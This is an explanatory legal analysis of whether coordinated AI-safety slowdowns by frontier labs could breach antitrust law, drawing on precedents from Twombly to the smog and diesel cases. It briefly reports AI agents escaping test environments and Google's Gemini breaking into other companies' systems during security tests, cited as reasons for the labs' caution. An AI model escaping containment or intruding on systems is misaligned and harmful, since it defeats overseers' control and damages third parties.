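The *Twombly* plaintiffs also cited a public remark by Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of one of the companies. He had told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might "turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right", which sounds as if he was keeping an informal agreement. The justices were not persuaded, because they looked at the newspaper coverage as a whole, in which Notebaert had also said that the business made no economic sense. The judge in *Buist* can likewise read the whole of Amodei's essay, not only the sentences the plaintiffs picked.

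*Buist* is unusual because the plaintiffs have many public statements, with names and times attached, but can point to little parallel slowing. Antitrust plaintiffs usually have evidence of parallel conduct and lack such statements. An agreement to slow down could still violate Section 1, which forbids the agreement whether or not anyone carries it out. But courts most often infer an agreement from parallel conduct, and to win damages the plaintiffs must also show that they lost money.

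If the court lets the complaint proceed, the plaintiffs can demand emails, chat logs and testimony. The defendants can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. To defeat that request, the plaintiffs must meet a higher standard than they did for the complaint. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), their evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

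### Plus factors

Plus factors are circumstances that let a court infer an agreement from merely parallel conduct. Courts have no fixed list, but they often look for acts against a company's own interest, opportunities to conspire, and an invitation that rivals took up.

A lab that slows down while its rivals race ends up worse off, as in the two-lab example. If it slows down anyway, a plaintiff can argue that it must have known what its rivals would do. The sacrifices that make a lab's statements credible to its rivals can therefore become evidence against it. But the Ninth Circuit gives this argument limited weight. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), guitar makers had each adopted minimum advertised prices under pressure from Guitar Center, the largest retailer. The court held that in a market with few sellers, a company may sensibly take a step that is profitable only if others follow, because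 it expects them to follow. It suggested that only an extreme sacrifice would point to an agreement.

The labs can also point to their own accidents to explain much of their caution. Google's Gemini, too, broke into three companies' systems during security tests, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September after its agents again escaped a test environment.

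The evidence of opportunity is stronger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's essay came out, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT-5.6, reports that the plaintiffs also allege a working group had existed since July. But competitors meet all the time, and courts do not infer an agreement from opportunity alone. The subject of the talks matters more. Lehane described the work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a response to AI safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That work could have consisted entirely of comparing test methods.

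The best precedent for the plaintiffs is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients in each letter. He demanded that they require the cheaper cinemas that showed films later to charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and stop showing the best films in double bills. The distributors largely complied, although nobody proved that they had discussed the demands with each other.

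The Supreme Court found an agreement anyway. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. Each risked losing business if it complied alone but could expect to profit if they all complied. The terms also departed sharply from past practice. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors, knowing what the manager was inviting them to do, "gave their adherence to the scheme and participated in it".

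Amodei's essay resembles that letter in some ways. He addressed all the frontier labs in public, so each knew that the others had read the proposal, and his plan works only if they all join. Three of them replied with approval the same day. But the cinema manager named a price and a practice to end, and the distributors enforced both. Amodei named no rate of progress, and he said that part of his plan must wait for the government, which makes it hard to accept on the spot.

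### Where petitioning immunity stops

Amodei's essay is also partly a petition, since he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier labs. That request is protected even though he made it publicly. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had paid for a deceptive publicity campaign to turn the public and lawmakers against the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act, because the railroads were trying to influence legislation.

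The protection also covers asking for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The request itself cannot be the violation, and the *Buist* plaintiffs accept that.

The immunity has three limits that matter to a lab.

The antitrust protection for lobbying does not cover a restraint that companies use to put pressure on the government. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city raised them, but the Supreme Court later ruled against the lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). They were free to campaign for higher fees, but not to withhold their services together to get them. Labs that jointly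 held back models until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position, even if the law was a good one.

The antitrust immunity for petitioning government doesn't automatically cover lobbying a private body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit (the tubing around electrical wires) recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. Many states routinely wrote the association's code into law, but the Supreme Court still refused immunity because the members who voted had an economic interest and no public authority. The members of a standards body founded by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also have an economic interest and no public authority.

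The last limit is that protected petitioning can still be used as evidence. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court noted that a judge may admit it to show the purpose and character of other conduct. So although the employees' July statement should not create liability by itself, the plaintiffs may still be able to show it to a jury as background to a private agreement, if they can find one.

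### Earlier cases about public talk

The lawsuits over airlines' "capacity discipline" have come closest to a full test of public statements under Section 1. Passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United in 2015. In 2016 the judge in Washington refused to dismiss the case. American then settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million. In 2023 the judge also denied summary judgment to Delta and United.

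The airlines talked about "discipline" without specifying a number of seats. That should worry the labs, because a court may let a case go ahead even if the alleged agreement is vague. But the passengers could also show that airlines had held back growth in seats while demand was recovering, unlike in earlier recoveries. The plaintiffs in *Buist* have no comparable change to point to so far.

In *Text Messaging*, customers accused AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, which together had about 90% of the market, of agreeing to raise the price of single text messages. The price had doubled from 10 to 20 cents while costs fell. In 2010 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, let the case proceed, though it eventually failed. The customers had alleged that the companies exchanged price information in a trade association, whose inner council urged "co-opetition", and then abruptly adopted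 similar prices.

After years of discovery, the customers' best document was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price increase "colusive" [sic]. The court found no sign that he had known of any contact with the other companies. In 2015 it upheld summary judgment for the defendants, because following a rival's price is legal even if it hurts customers. The discussions in that case were mostly private, and although the companies' meetings had made an agreement seem plausible to the court in 2010, they were not enough to prove one in 2015.

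Two Ninth Circuit decisions will probably matter more in the *Buist* case, which is in San Francisco. In *Petroleum Products* (1990), oil companies had publicly announced changes to wholesale prices and dealer discounts. The court let the case go to a jury, partly because the announcements seemed to do little except help the companies coordinate. A statement is therefore safer if it is also useful to someone other than a rival. In the *DRAM* case (2022), buyers accused Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix of jointly limiting the supply of memory chips, relying partly on executives' public comments about supply. The court upheld the dismissal because each company could have chosen to limit supply in its own interest.

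The *DRAM* decision weakens the *Buist* plaintiffs' case, because the chip buyers in that case could at least allege that the manufacturers had all slowed their growth in supply.

A company can also get into trouble when nobody accepts its proposal. An invitation to collude is an offer to a rival to restrict competition. An unaccepted offer is not an agreement, so Section 1 doesn't reach it, but the FTC pursues such offers under Section 5 of the FTC Act. (If the two companies would dominate a market together, the offer can also be attempted monopolisation under Section 2. A court held this in 1984 after the head of American Airlines had telephoned the head of Braniff and proposed that both raise fares by 20%.)

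Valassis, which printed booklets of coupons for newspapers, was in a price war with its only competitor, News America. In July 2004 Valassis's chief executive used an earnings call to propose a truce, knowing that News America would be listening. He said Valassis would stop fighting for a larger share and would quote News America's customers no less than a stated minimum price. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, the price war would resume. News America didn't accept, but the FTC thought investors had no need for that much detail about Valassis's plans, and in 2006 it obtained an order forbidding Valassis to make such offers.

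According to the FTC, U-Haul's chairman, Joe Shoen, told managers to raise truck rental rates and then let Budget, a competitor, know that it should follow. On an earnings call in February 2008, he said that U-Haul was trying to lead prices up and would keep its rates high for a while to give Budget time to respond. His private instructions made his meaning on the call hard to dispute. U-Haul accepted an FTC order in 2010.

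An older FTC order, against Stone Container in 1998, concerned a cut in output. The company made linerboard, which is used in cardboard boxes. After an industry price increase failed, it publicly announced that it would temporarily shut mills to reduce inventories. The FTC treated the announcement, together with the company's direct contacts with competitors, as an invitation to restrict supply and raise prices. A lab that announced a training halt and hinted that rivals should copy it would be doing something similar, though for a different reason.

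All three companies settled, so no court ruled on how far Section 5 extends. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5, so proving that Amodei invited his rivals to slow down would not be enough for the *Buist* plaintiffs, who must also prove that someone accepted.

### Four kinds of sentence

"Government should require this" is the safest of the four statements because petitioning immunity covers it. Labs can say it together and coordinate how they say it.

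A lab that says "we will slow down" is describing its own decision, which customers, investors and regulators have reason to want to know about. OpenAI's stated reason for delaying Astra concerned one model and didn't depend on anyone else. The risk that public statements will be judged an agreement grows if a lab gives details that only a rival could use, such as the size of its next three training runs, or if several labs make announcements in turn and each adjusts to the last.

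"We will slow down if they do" has the form of an invitation to collude, because it tells rivals what the speaker wants from them and what they will get in return. Anthropic made this kind of offer in June, and its insistence on verification resembles Valassis's plan to watch News America's behaviour. The FTC would still have a weak case, because Anthropic named no product or quantity, set a condition that nobody could yet meet, and was contributing to a public debate about policy. An offer to train nothing above a stated size until March, provided that OpenAI and Google did the same, would be much riskier legally. If both then stopped, a plaintiff could apply *Interstate Circuit* almost unchanged.

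"I agree" expresses an opinion when it answers a warning, but it can be an acceptance when it answers a conditional offer. Amodei's essay contains a warning, a unilateral promise, a request to governments and a proposal for joint limits, and those who replied on 12 September did not distinguish between them. Musk's "Dario is right" could refer to any of the four. Hassabis kept more distance by saying that the details still need work, so he had presumably not agreed to them yet. Altman's "we need to pace the frontier" is the most open to being read as agreement with competitors, because "we" could mean society, the industry or the companies that were already talking to each other.

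### How strong the case is

The plaintiffs' best argument combines the posts with the private talks. Three of the four companies were discussing common standards before the essay appeared. Its author proposed joint limits and knew they raised a legal problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written days earlier that he expected voluntary slowdowns until common safety thresholds were in place, according to Hetzscholdt. Rivals then endorsed the essay within hours, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's evaluators. On this view, the labs had agreed that progress should be slower than it would be under competition, and were leaving how much slower for later. Cartels do sometimes work that way, and the airlines' "discipline" was little more precise.

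The defendants can answer that publicly agreeing with an essay doesn't commit a lab to a date, a quantity or a product. One way to test this defence is to ask what would have broken the supposed agreement. A member of a price cartel breaks it by charging less than the agreed price. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.2 Sol in November, no one could have said whether the release broke an agreement. If nothing a lab did would count as cheating, it is hard to see what the companies had committed to.

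The labs can also argue that each of them could follow the pacing Amodei described, taking adequate time to make each model safe, without the others. SpaceXAI has a further defence because it was not included in any of the reported private talks, so the case against it rests largely on Musk's endorsement.

The defendants seem to have the stronger case on the public evidence. A complaint based on the posts alone should not survive a motion to dismiss, given *Twombly* and the *DRAM* decision. The private talks make the outcome less certain for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a judge might allow discovery into what they discussed. The case would then depend on whether the documents showed shared tests or a shared timetable.

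### Choosing words

A lab leader who wants to support a slowdown can do so publicly. The invented sentences in each pair below make roughly the same point but carry different levels of legal risk.

| Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|
| "Congress should require outside tests before any frontier model is released." | "Until Congress acts, the labs should hold each other to these tests." |
| "We are delaying this model because it failed our hacking tests." | "We are delaying this model and will see whether others do the same." |
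| "We would support a legal limit that applied to every lab." | "We will keep to this limit for as long as our rivals do." |
| "The essay is right about the danger from AI agents." | "We agree with the plan and will do our part." |

The sentences on the left are about a law, the speaker's own model or a fact about the world, while those on the right are about what competitors will do. Mentioning dates, model sizes or release schedules raises the risk further, as does promising to monitor whether rivals comply. "We" is best used only for the speaker's own company.

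Careful public wording will not protect a lab whose private messages contradict it, as U-Haul's did. A lab is also in a stronger position if it decides on a delay before a rival calls for one. OpenAI delayed Astra in early August, more than a month before Amodei's essay. If it recorded its reasons at the time, a plaintiff will struggle to present that delay as part of a deal made on 12 September. A lab that first announces a delay the day after a rival has called for one will need better records to show that it decided independently.

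## Judging whether an agreed slowdown would be illegal

Suppose the three labs from the earlier example promise in writing to release no new model before March, because AI agents have been escaping from test environments. A plaintiff with that document can easily prove an agreement, so the court can go straight to choosing between the per se rule and the rule of reason.

### The argument for the per se rule

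*NCAA v. Board of Regents* concerned an agreed limit on output. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could televise. Under its plan for 1982 to 1985, no college could appear on television more than six times in two years or sell its television rights outside the plan. The NCAA said it was protecting stadium attendance.

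The U.S. Supreme Court found that competitors had limited how much each of them could sell, and it had held such limits unreasonable before. It also wrote that "good motives will not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice". The March promise puts the same kind of limit on models, and by that reasoning the labs' fear that agents will escape would not justify it.

The labs might reply that the promise limits research and not output, since customers can still use the existing models as much as they like. Fowler (1971), in *Sherman Act*, a law review note about carmakers, addressed a similar point. Fowler argued that because price-fixing is illegal per se even though it leaves the product on sale, there is a stronger case for making it illegal to agree to keep a product off the market or stop the research behind it.

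The rule is so strict that, in the price-fixing case *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), a federal appeals court held that even considering the claimed benefits would have been a legal error (cited in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

### The argument for the rule of reason

The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some limits, such as the size of the field and the number of players. AI labs, however, can each build and sell a model without their rivals' help. The law professor Alan Meese (2021) reads the decision as exempting sports leagues from the per se rule, so that courts judge their restraints under the rule of reason however harmful they look.

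The NCAA lost anyway, because its plan had raised prices and reduced the number of games on television, and the U.S. Supreme Court therefore put a heavy burden on it to justify the plan. The Court also rejected lack of market power as a defence. Most plaintiffs fail to prove harm under the rule of reason, but the three labs could not count on that, because the harm is fairly obvious when competitors agree to sell less.

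The labs can also argue that a safety pause is new, since no court has ruled on such an agreement. Felstead cites the NCAA case for the idea that courts may decline to apply the rule to arrangements they lack experience with. But the U.S. Supreme Court expressly said in that case that its decision was not based on inexperience. In a footnote, it accepted that inexperience is a reason for caution, then added that limits on price and output are generally harmful enough to condemn without studying the industry. Novelty therefore helps the labs only if they can show that their deal is more than a limit on output.

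Labs could bring an agreed slowdown under the rule of reason by making it ancillary, meaning a subordinate part of a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), two retailers had built a store together and agreed not to sell each other's main products there. The Seventh Circuit applied the rule of reason because each retailer might have refused to join the project if the other could undercut it from the same building.

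The labs could, for instance, jointly build a test of whether agents can break out of a closed environment. Each lab submits an unreleased model, and all agree not to release a model while it is being tested, for at most 30 days. The restraint is small and helps the project work, since a lab may not want to expose its model's weaknesses to rivals who could launch the next day. A promise to hold back every model until March goes far beyond what a joint test needs. The federal statute that guarantees the rule of reason to joint research ventures would not help the labs much either, because it excludes agreements that restrict output (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

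### Why safety may not count as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, the labs would need a justification that the court accepts. The engineering profession offered public safety as its justification in the 1970s.

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted an ethical rule against competitive bidding. Members could not give prospective clients price information that would let them compare engineers before choosing one. If a client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The Justice Department sued in 1972. The Society replied that engineers competing on price would cut corners in their designs, and that giving work to the lowest bidder regardless of skill would endanger the public.

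The trial judge made no finding on whether price competition among engineers would endanger safety, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that none was needed. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The Society's rule could improve safety only by keeping fees above the competitive level, so its defence confirmed that the rule suppressed competition. Congress had assumed that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, and the Court refused to consider whether that was true for engineers. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes it should be treated differently has to ask Congress for an exemption.

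An agreement among the labs to slow down would make the public safer only if they released less, or released it later, than they would have under competition. Any evidence that the agreement works would therefore also be evidence that it restrains trade.

The decision leaves some room for caution. An engineer could still decide alone not to discuss prices before understanding a job. In a footnote, the Court noted that lower courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a company markets a product, provided that the limits did not harm competition and were ancillary to protecting the public. Its example was *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products had stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional products to the general public. An agreement among labs to give a model's hacking abilities only to vetted users would fit this footnote better than an agreement to stop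 releasing models, but the labs would still have to show that it did not harm competition.

### When the danger falls on outsiders

The Court's reasoning works best when the buyer bears the danger. Car buyers have a reason to pay for better brakes, but people choosing a chatbot have much less reason to pay for protection against a swarm of agents that might take over other people's computers. Competition for customers may therefore do little to protect those most at risk. Felstead thinks there may be merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the transaction. He suggests that a court might be more charitable to a pause that is triggered by test results and monitored.

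A badly designed bridge can also kill drivers who never hired the engineer, and the Society still lost, so the labs would have to rely on the size of the danger. Courts can compensate the victims of a collapsed bridge, but they may not be able to do anything useful after an AI catastrophe. An exception for dangers on that scale would also leave the Sherman Act in force for nearly every other product. But a judge would first have to decide that the danger is real, which is disputed, and a former White House adviser calls the fear of it a panic. The Supreme Court wanted Congress to make decisions of that kind.

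Later cases have been slightly more permissive. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), chiropractors sued over a boycott by doctors who considered their methods unscientific. The Seventh Circuit allowed a defence based on patient care, but the association had to show that its concern was genuine, reasonable and its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. It failed to show this at the retrial, partly because it could have tried educating the public. The labs have better evidence than the association did that their concern is reasonable, because they have had accidents of their own. They could also argue that, because they are racing each other, acting alone would not have been enough.

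In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit considered an agreement among leading universities not to use financial aid to compete for students. It sent the case back for a fuller hearing because the agreement might have improved education and opened it to more students. The universities had a better chance with that argument because they could present a social benefit as a better product.

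The labs could argue that a joint safety rule benefits competition because it could increase sales. Many businesses may refuse to use AI agents that might break into a stranger's network, and an accident with one lab's agent may deter them from using any lab's agents. A plaintiff would reply that each lab could earn its customers' trust on its own by passing outside tests.

The Supreme Court was no more sympathetic in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). It unanimously rejected the argument that limits on benefits for student athletes deserved more lenient treatment because they served social aims beyond competition, and again said that such requests should go to Congress. A defence that relied only on preventing a catastrophe would therefore probably fail today.

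### The American smog case

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust enforcement for agreeing to slow down a technology. In the first case, the federal government had encouraged American manufacturers to work together on devices to control exhaust fumes. Time reported that in January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of cooperating to impede pollution control.

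Fifteen states made similar accusations in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They said the companies had agreed to do their research on a non-competitive basis, restrict publicity about it and install new devices only on a common date. In 1961 the companies allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 model year before fitting cars sold outside California with a device that reduced crankcase fumes. They could have fitted it a year earlier, and at least some had been willing to.

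A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The Justice Department settled its civil suit, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1969), after eight months of negotiation, and the judge approved the settlement. The companies agreed to end their cooperation but admitted nothing. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the per se rule applied.

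A later version of the decree, the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the companies from agreeing to delay the devices or otherwise restrain each other's decisions about when to install them. It allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful. Those terms would probably allow the labs' shared test but forbid their March date.

The states and cities got very little from their own suits. They wanted the carmakers to fit pollution-control devices to cars already on the road, but the Ninth Circuit refused to order this in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The alleged conspiracy had ended, and the remaining harm was to the air, not to competition. The judges declined to use the antitrust laws for a purpose Congress had not intended.

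That reasoning could also hurt the labs. If repairing harm from pollution was outside the purpose of antitrust law, a court may decide that preventing an AI disaster is too, and decline to weigh it as a benefit of the slowdown.

### The European diesel case

The second case concerned BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), they held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014 about removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The technology injects a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and a car with a bigger tank can use more of it between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between AdBlue refills.

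The Commission objected that the carmakers could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so. It did not accuse them of breaking emission limits in this case. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said they had avoided competing to use "this technology’s full potential", according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning*. All the companies admitted their part, and Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

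Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* notes that the case was the first in which the Commission treated a limit on technical development as a cartel. Because the theory was new, the Commission reduced the fines by 20%, a reduction that Kramer Levin also describes. It did not object to some of the engineers' joint work, such as standardising the nozzle for filling the tank.

Both cases show that enforcers will treat an agreement to develop a technology more slowly as a restraint, even if nobody fixes prices. They also show that neither official encouragement nor compliance with emission limits is a safe defence.

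But the carmakers held back technology that protected the public, while the labs would hold back technology that endangers it. This difference may well affect whether an enforcer sues. It may matter less to a judge, because in both cases customers wait longer for a product than they would under competition. A closer parallel to the diesel agreement would be labs agreeing not to test their models more thoroughly than the law requires. Labs also compete on safety to some extent, so a common standard that discouraged any of them from exceeding it would be hard to distinguish from that agreement.

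### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

A pause until a fixed date stops safe models along with dangerous ones. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a more selective scheme, which Felstead analyses. Suppose lab A is training a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks.

The scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, and lab A's model fails one. A then stops training that model, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research. When labs B and C learn of the failure, they do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

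A lab could take the first two steps by itself. The antitrust problem starts with the third, when A's failure stops B and C from working on models that may not have failed anything. The ban on publishing related research may be sensible, since that research could spread dangerous knowledge, but the ban also resembles the limits on publicity in the smog case.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who makes the labs pause.

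Under **voluntary pausing**, the labs promise nothing, though the public may press them to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk because there is no agreement. But if labs B and C paused every time lab A told them of a failure, a plaintiff might argue that the three had a tacit agreement.

In a **pausing agreement**, the labs sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures and to pause. Felstead considers the legal risk high because a court could treat the agreement as a plain output restriction and apply the per se rule.

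Under a mutual auditor arrangement, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests every model and tells the labs when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend. If the auditor is independent and the tests are objective and leave it no discretion, the labs have an arguable case that courts should apply the rule of reason. But one lab's failed test still restricts another lab's output. Separate contracts may not help much, since the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* were found to have conspired even though they signed nothing with each other.

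Felstead sees no antitrust risk if the law requires the labs to pause, but a legislature or regulator would have to impose that requirement.

The labs could make the auditor version legally safer by dropping the third step, so that each lab stops only when its own model fails. They would lose some protection, because B might be weeks away from the same dangerous ability. They could reduce that loss by having the auditor test B's model promptly after A's model fails, so that any pause by B would still be based on what its own model can do.

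OpenAI's charter shows how a voluntary pause can turn into an agreement. The company promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent to its help, and the charter says OpenAI would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". Those agreements could restrict output. However, the charter is so vague about when the promise applies that the promise may never take effect.

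### What makes a pause work also proves the agreement

Felstead points out that even a carefully drafted pause agreement needs commitment, notice, verification and penalties, and that each of these helps a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists and what its terms are.

A commitment gives each lab a reason to expect the others to hold back, but it is also what a plaintiff has to prove. When lab A gives notice, lab B learns when to stop, but also learns that A's next product is late, which rivals normally keep from each other. Verification makes cheating harder to hide, and it leaves records of what the labs promised and whether they complied.

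Penalties are the hardest part of an agreement to defend. In 1951 the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all its home games. The NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, four colleges refused to play there, and Pennsylvania gave in. Thirty years later, the NCAA threatened to punish colleges that took a better offer from NBC, and most of them backed out. The trial judge called the NCAA a "classic cartel", partly because it could punish members who broke its rules. Leaving penalties out of a written agreement would not necessarily make it legal. The engineers said they had never enforced their ban on bidding, but the trial judge in their case found that they had policed it by contacting members and clients.

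The contract behind a working pause would define cheating, so the labs could not argue, as the defendants in *Buist* can, that nothing would have counted as cheating. A vague understanding is harder to prove but less likely to slow anyone down. The labs can avoid this trade-off only if the pause is lawful in itself or a government orders it.

Checks that a lab accepts on its own, such as embedded evaluators, are less of a legal problem because they can give its rivals information without the lab promising to slow down.

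### What a slowdown could cost in damages

In a hypothetical case, ten million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and an illegal slowdown costs them 5% of the value of their subscriptions for six months. Each loses $1 a month, or $6 in total. Together they lose $60 million, which the court triples to $180 million.

To recover those damages, the subscribers would first have to prove an agreement and persuade the court that it was illegal. The Clayton Act also requires a loss to their "business or property", and the money they paid for a worse product should qualify. They must then show that the agreement caused the loss. If the labs prove that their own accidents would have delayed the same models for four of the six months, the damages would cover only the other two and fall to $20 million, or $60 million when tripled.

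The loss must also come from reduced competition. Subscribers who received a weaker model because the labs had stopped competing would probably meet that requirement.

A class action adds the problem of whether subscribers are all harmed in the same way. Fowler explains that the judge in the smog litigation refused to let plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the United States because smog had harmed different people in different ways. He contrasted this with price-fixing, where every buyer pays too much. Subscribers fall somewhere in between, because they all pay the same price, but a six-month wait for a better model may hurt a programmer a lot and go unnoticed by someone who uses the chatbot for recipes.

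The 5% is the hardest number to prove. An economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, and how much more they would have been worth to customers. Those models might also have cost more. The plaintiffs could compare what customers paid before and after earlier models came out, but the labs would dispute every step of the estimate.

Subscriptions may account for only a small part of the damages. If business customers spent $10 billion on the same models over those six months and also lost 5% of that, their claim would be $500 million, or $1.5 billion when tripled.

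An injunction could damage the slowdown more than any of these sums would. The universities that sued the NCAA obtained a preliminary injunction long before the trial. The smog plaintiffs failed partly because the alleged conspiracy had ended, but the Ninth Circuit confirmed that courts can stop an ongoing violation. Subscribers seeking an injunction need only show that the pause threatens them with a loss, without quantifying it. If a judge granted an injunction in the second month of a six-month pause, the labs would have to stop coordinating four months early.

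## Setting joint safety standards and sharing information lawfully

Labs can do a good deal of safety work together without limiting what anyone sells, and courts would judge most of it under the rule of reason. The table ranks six kinds of cooperation from safest to riskiest.

| Activity | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low | Each lab decides alone what to publish, and customers can read it too |
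| Sharing reports of attacks and misuse | Low | The reports are about attackers, not about the labs' plans |
| Developing common test methods | Low to moderate | Each lab still decides what to do about its results, but a biased test can shut out a rival |
| Setting common release thresholds | Moderate to high | A threshold can determine which models reach the market, and when |
| Exchanging training or release plans | High | Rivals can use the plans to hold back together |
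| Refusing to deal with labs that do not comply | Very high | It shuts out a competitor, and a court may condemn it per se |

Details can raise or lower an activity's antitrust risk. For example, an agreement among labs on what not to publish would be much riskier than publishing.

### What rivals may tell each other

Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but two Supreme Court cases about timber show when it can become illegal. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), hardwood producers with about a third of national output reported their sales, stocks and production to their trade association. The association passed the details on to all members, asked them to estimate their future output and warned them against producing too much. The Court found an illegal conspiracy. In *Maple Flooring v. United States* (1925), flooring makers exchanged average costs and past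 sales figures. They published their statistics and did not discuss future prices, and the Court allowed the exchange.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, the federal appeals court in New York considered how concentrated the market was, how recent and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. Frontier AI has few sellers, so labs need to be especially careful about what data they share.

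A report that agents escaped through a flaw in widely used software helps every lab and reveals little about anyone's products. But if the report also names an unreleased model and estimates how long the repair will take, rivals learn that a product will be late. The lab can usually remove those details without making the warning less useful.

Labs already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has groups working on biological, nuclear and cyber risks. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone breaks a developer's terms of service by collecting its model's answers to train a competing model.

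Sharing the signs of such an attack is much like sharing a threat report, though somewhat riskier because the suspected attackers are also competitors. Each lab may close accounts that break its own terms, but if the labs agreed on a shared blacklist, they would be jointly refusing to deal with a rival.

Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, would not discuss the arrangement when asked on 16 April. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said the division monitors such matters and talks every day about how to keep American AI strong without allowing unlawful collaboration. He was open to "creative solutions", which is mildly encouraging but gives a lab nothing to rely on in court.

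### How a safety standard becomes illegal

A biased safety standard can keep a good product from its customers. The Supreme Court has dealt with this in three cases, about gas burners, boilers and electrical conduit.

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival burner makers, gave a seal of approval to burners that passed its tests, and twice refused it to Radiant Burners. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests were not objective, and that its competitors had influenced them. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court revived the suit, which the lower courts had dismissed. The company did not have to show harm to the public, because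 a joint refusal of this kind fell under the per se rule.

The safety standard in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) was sound, but a competitor got to interpret it. The society published a boiler safety code that most states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay and won an important customer.

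A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and the chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about time delays, and the chairman then drafted the society's answer, which implied that devices with time delays were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the answer against Hydrolevel, which eventually went out of business. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. A standards body therefore has to watch its own volunteers, and an AI standards body would probably draw many of them from the leading labs.

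In *Allied Tube*, steel conduit makers packed an association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They had no permanent control over the association but needed to win only one vote. The jury put the plastic manufacturer's losses at $3.8 million, before damages were tripled. The Supreme Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedures keep members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

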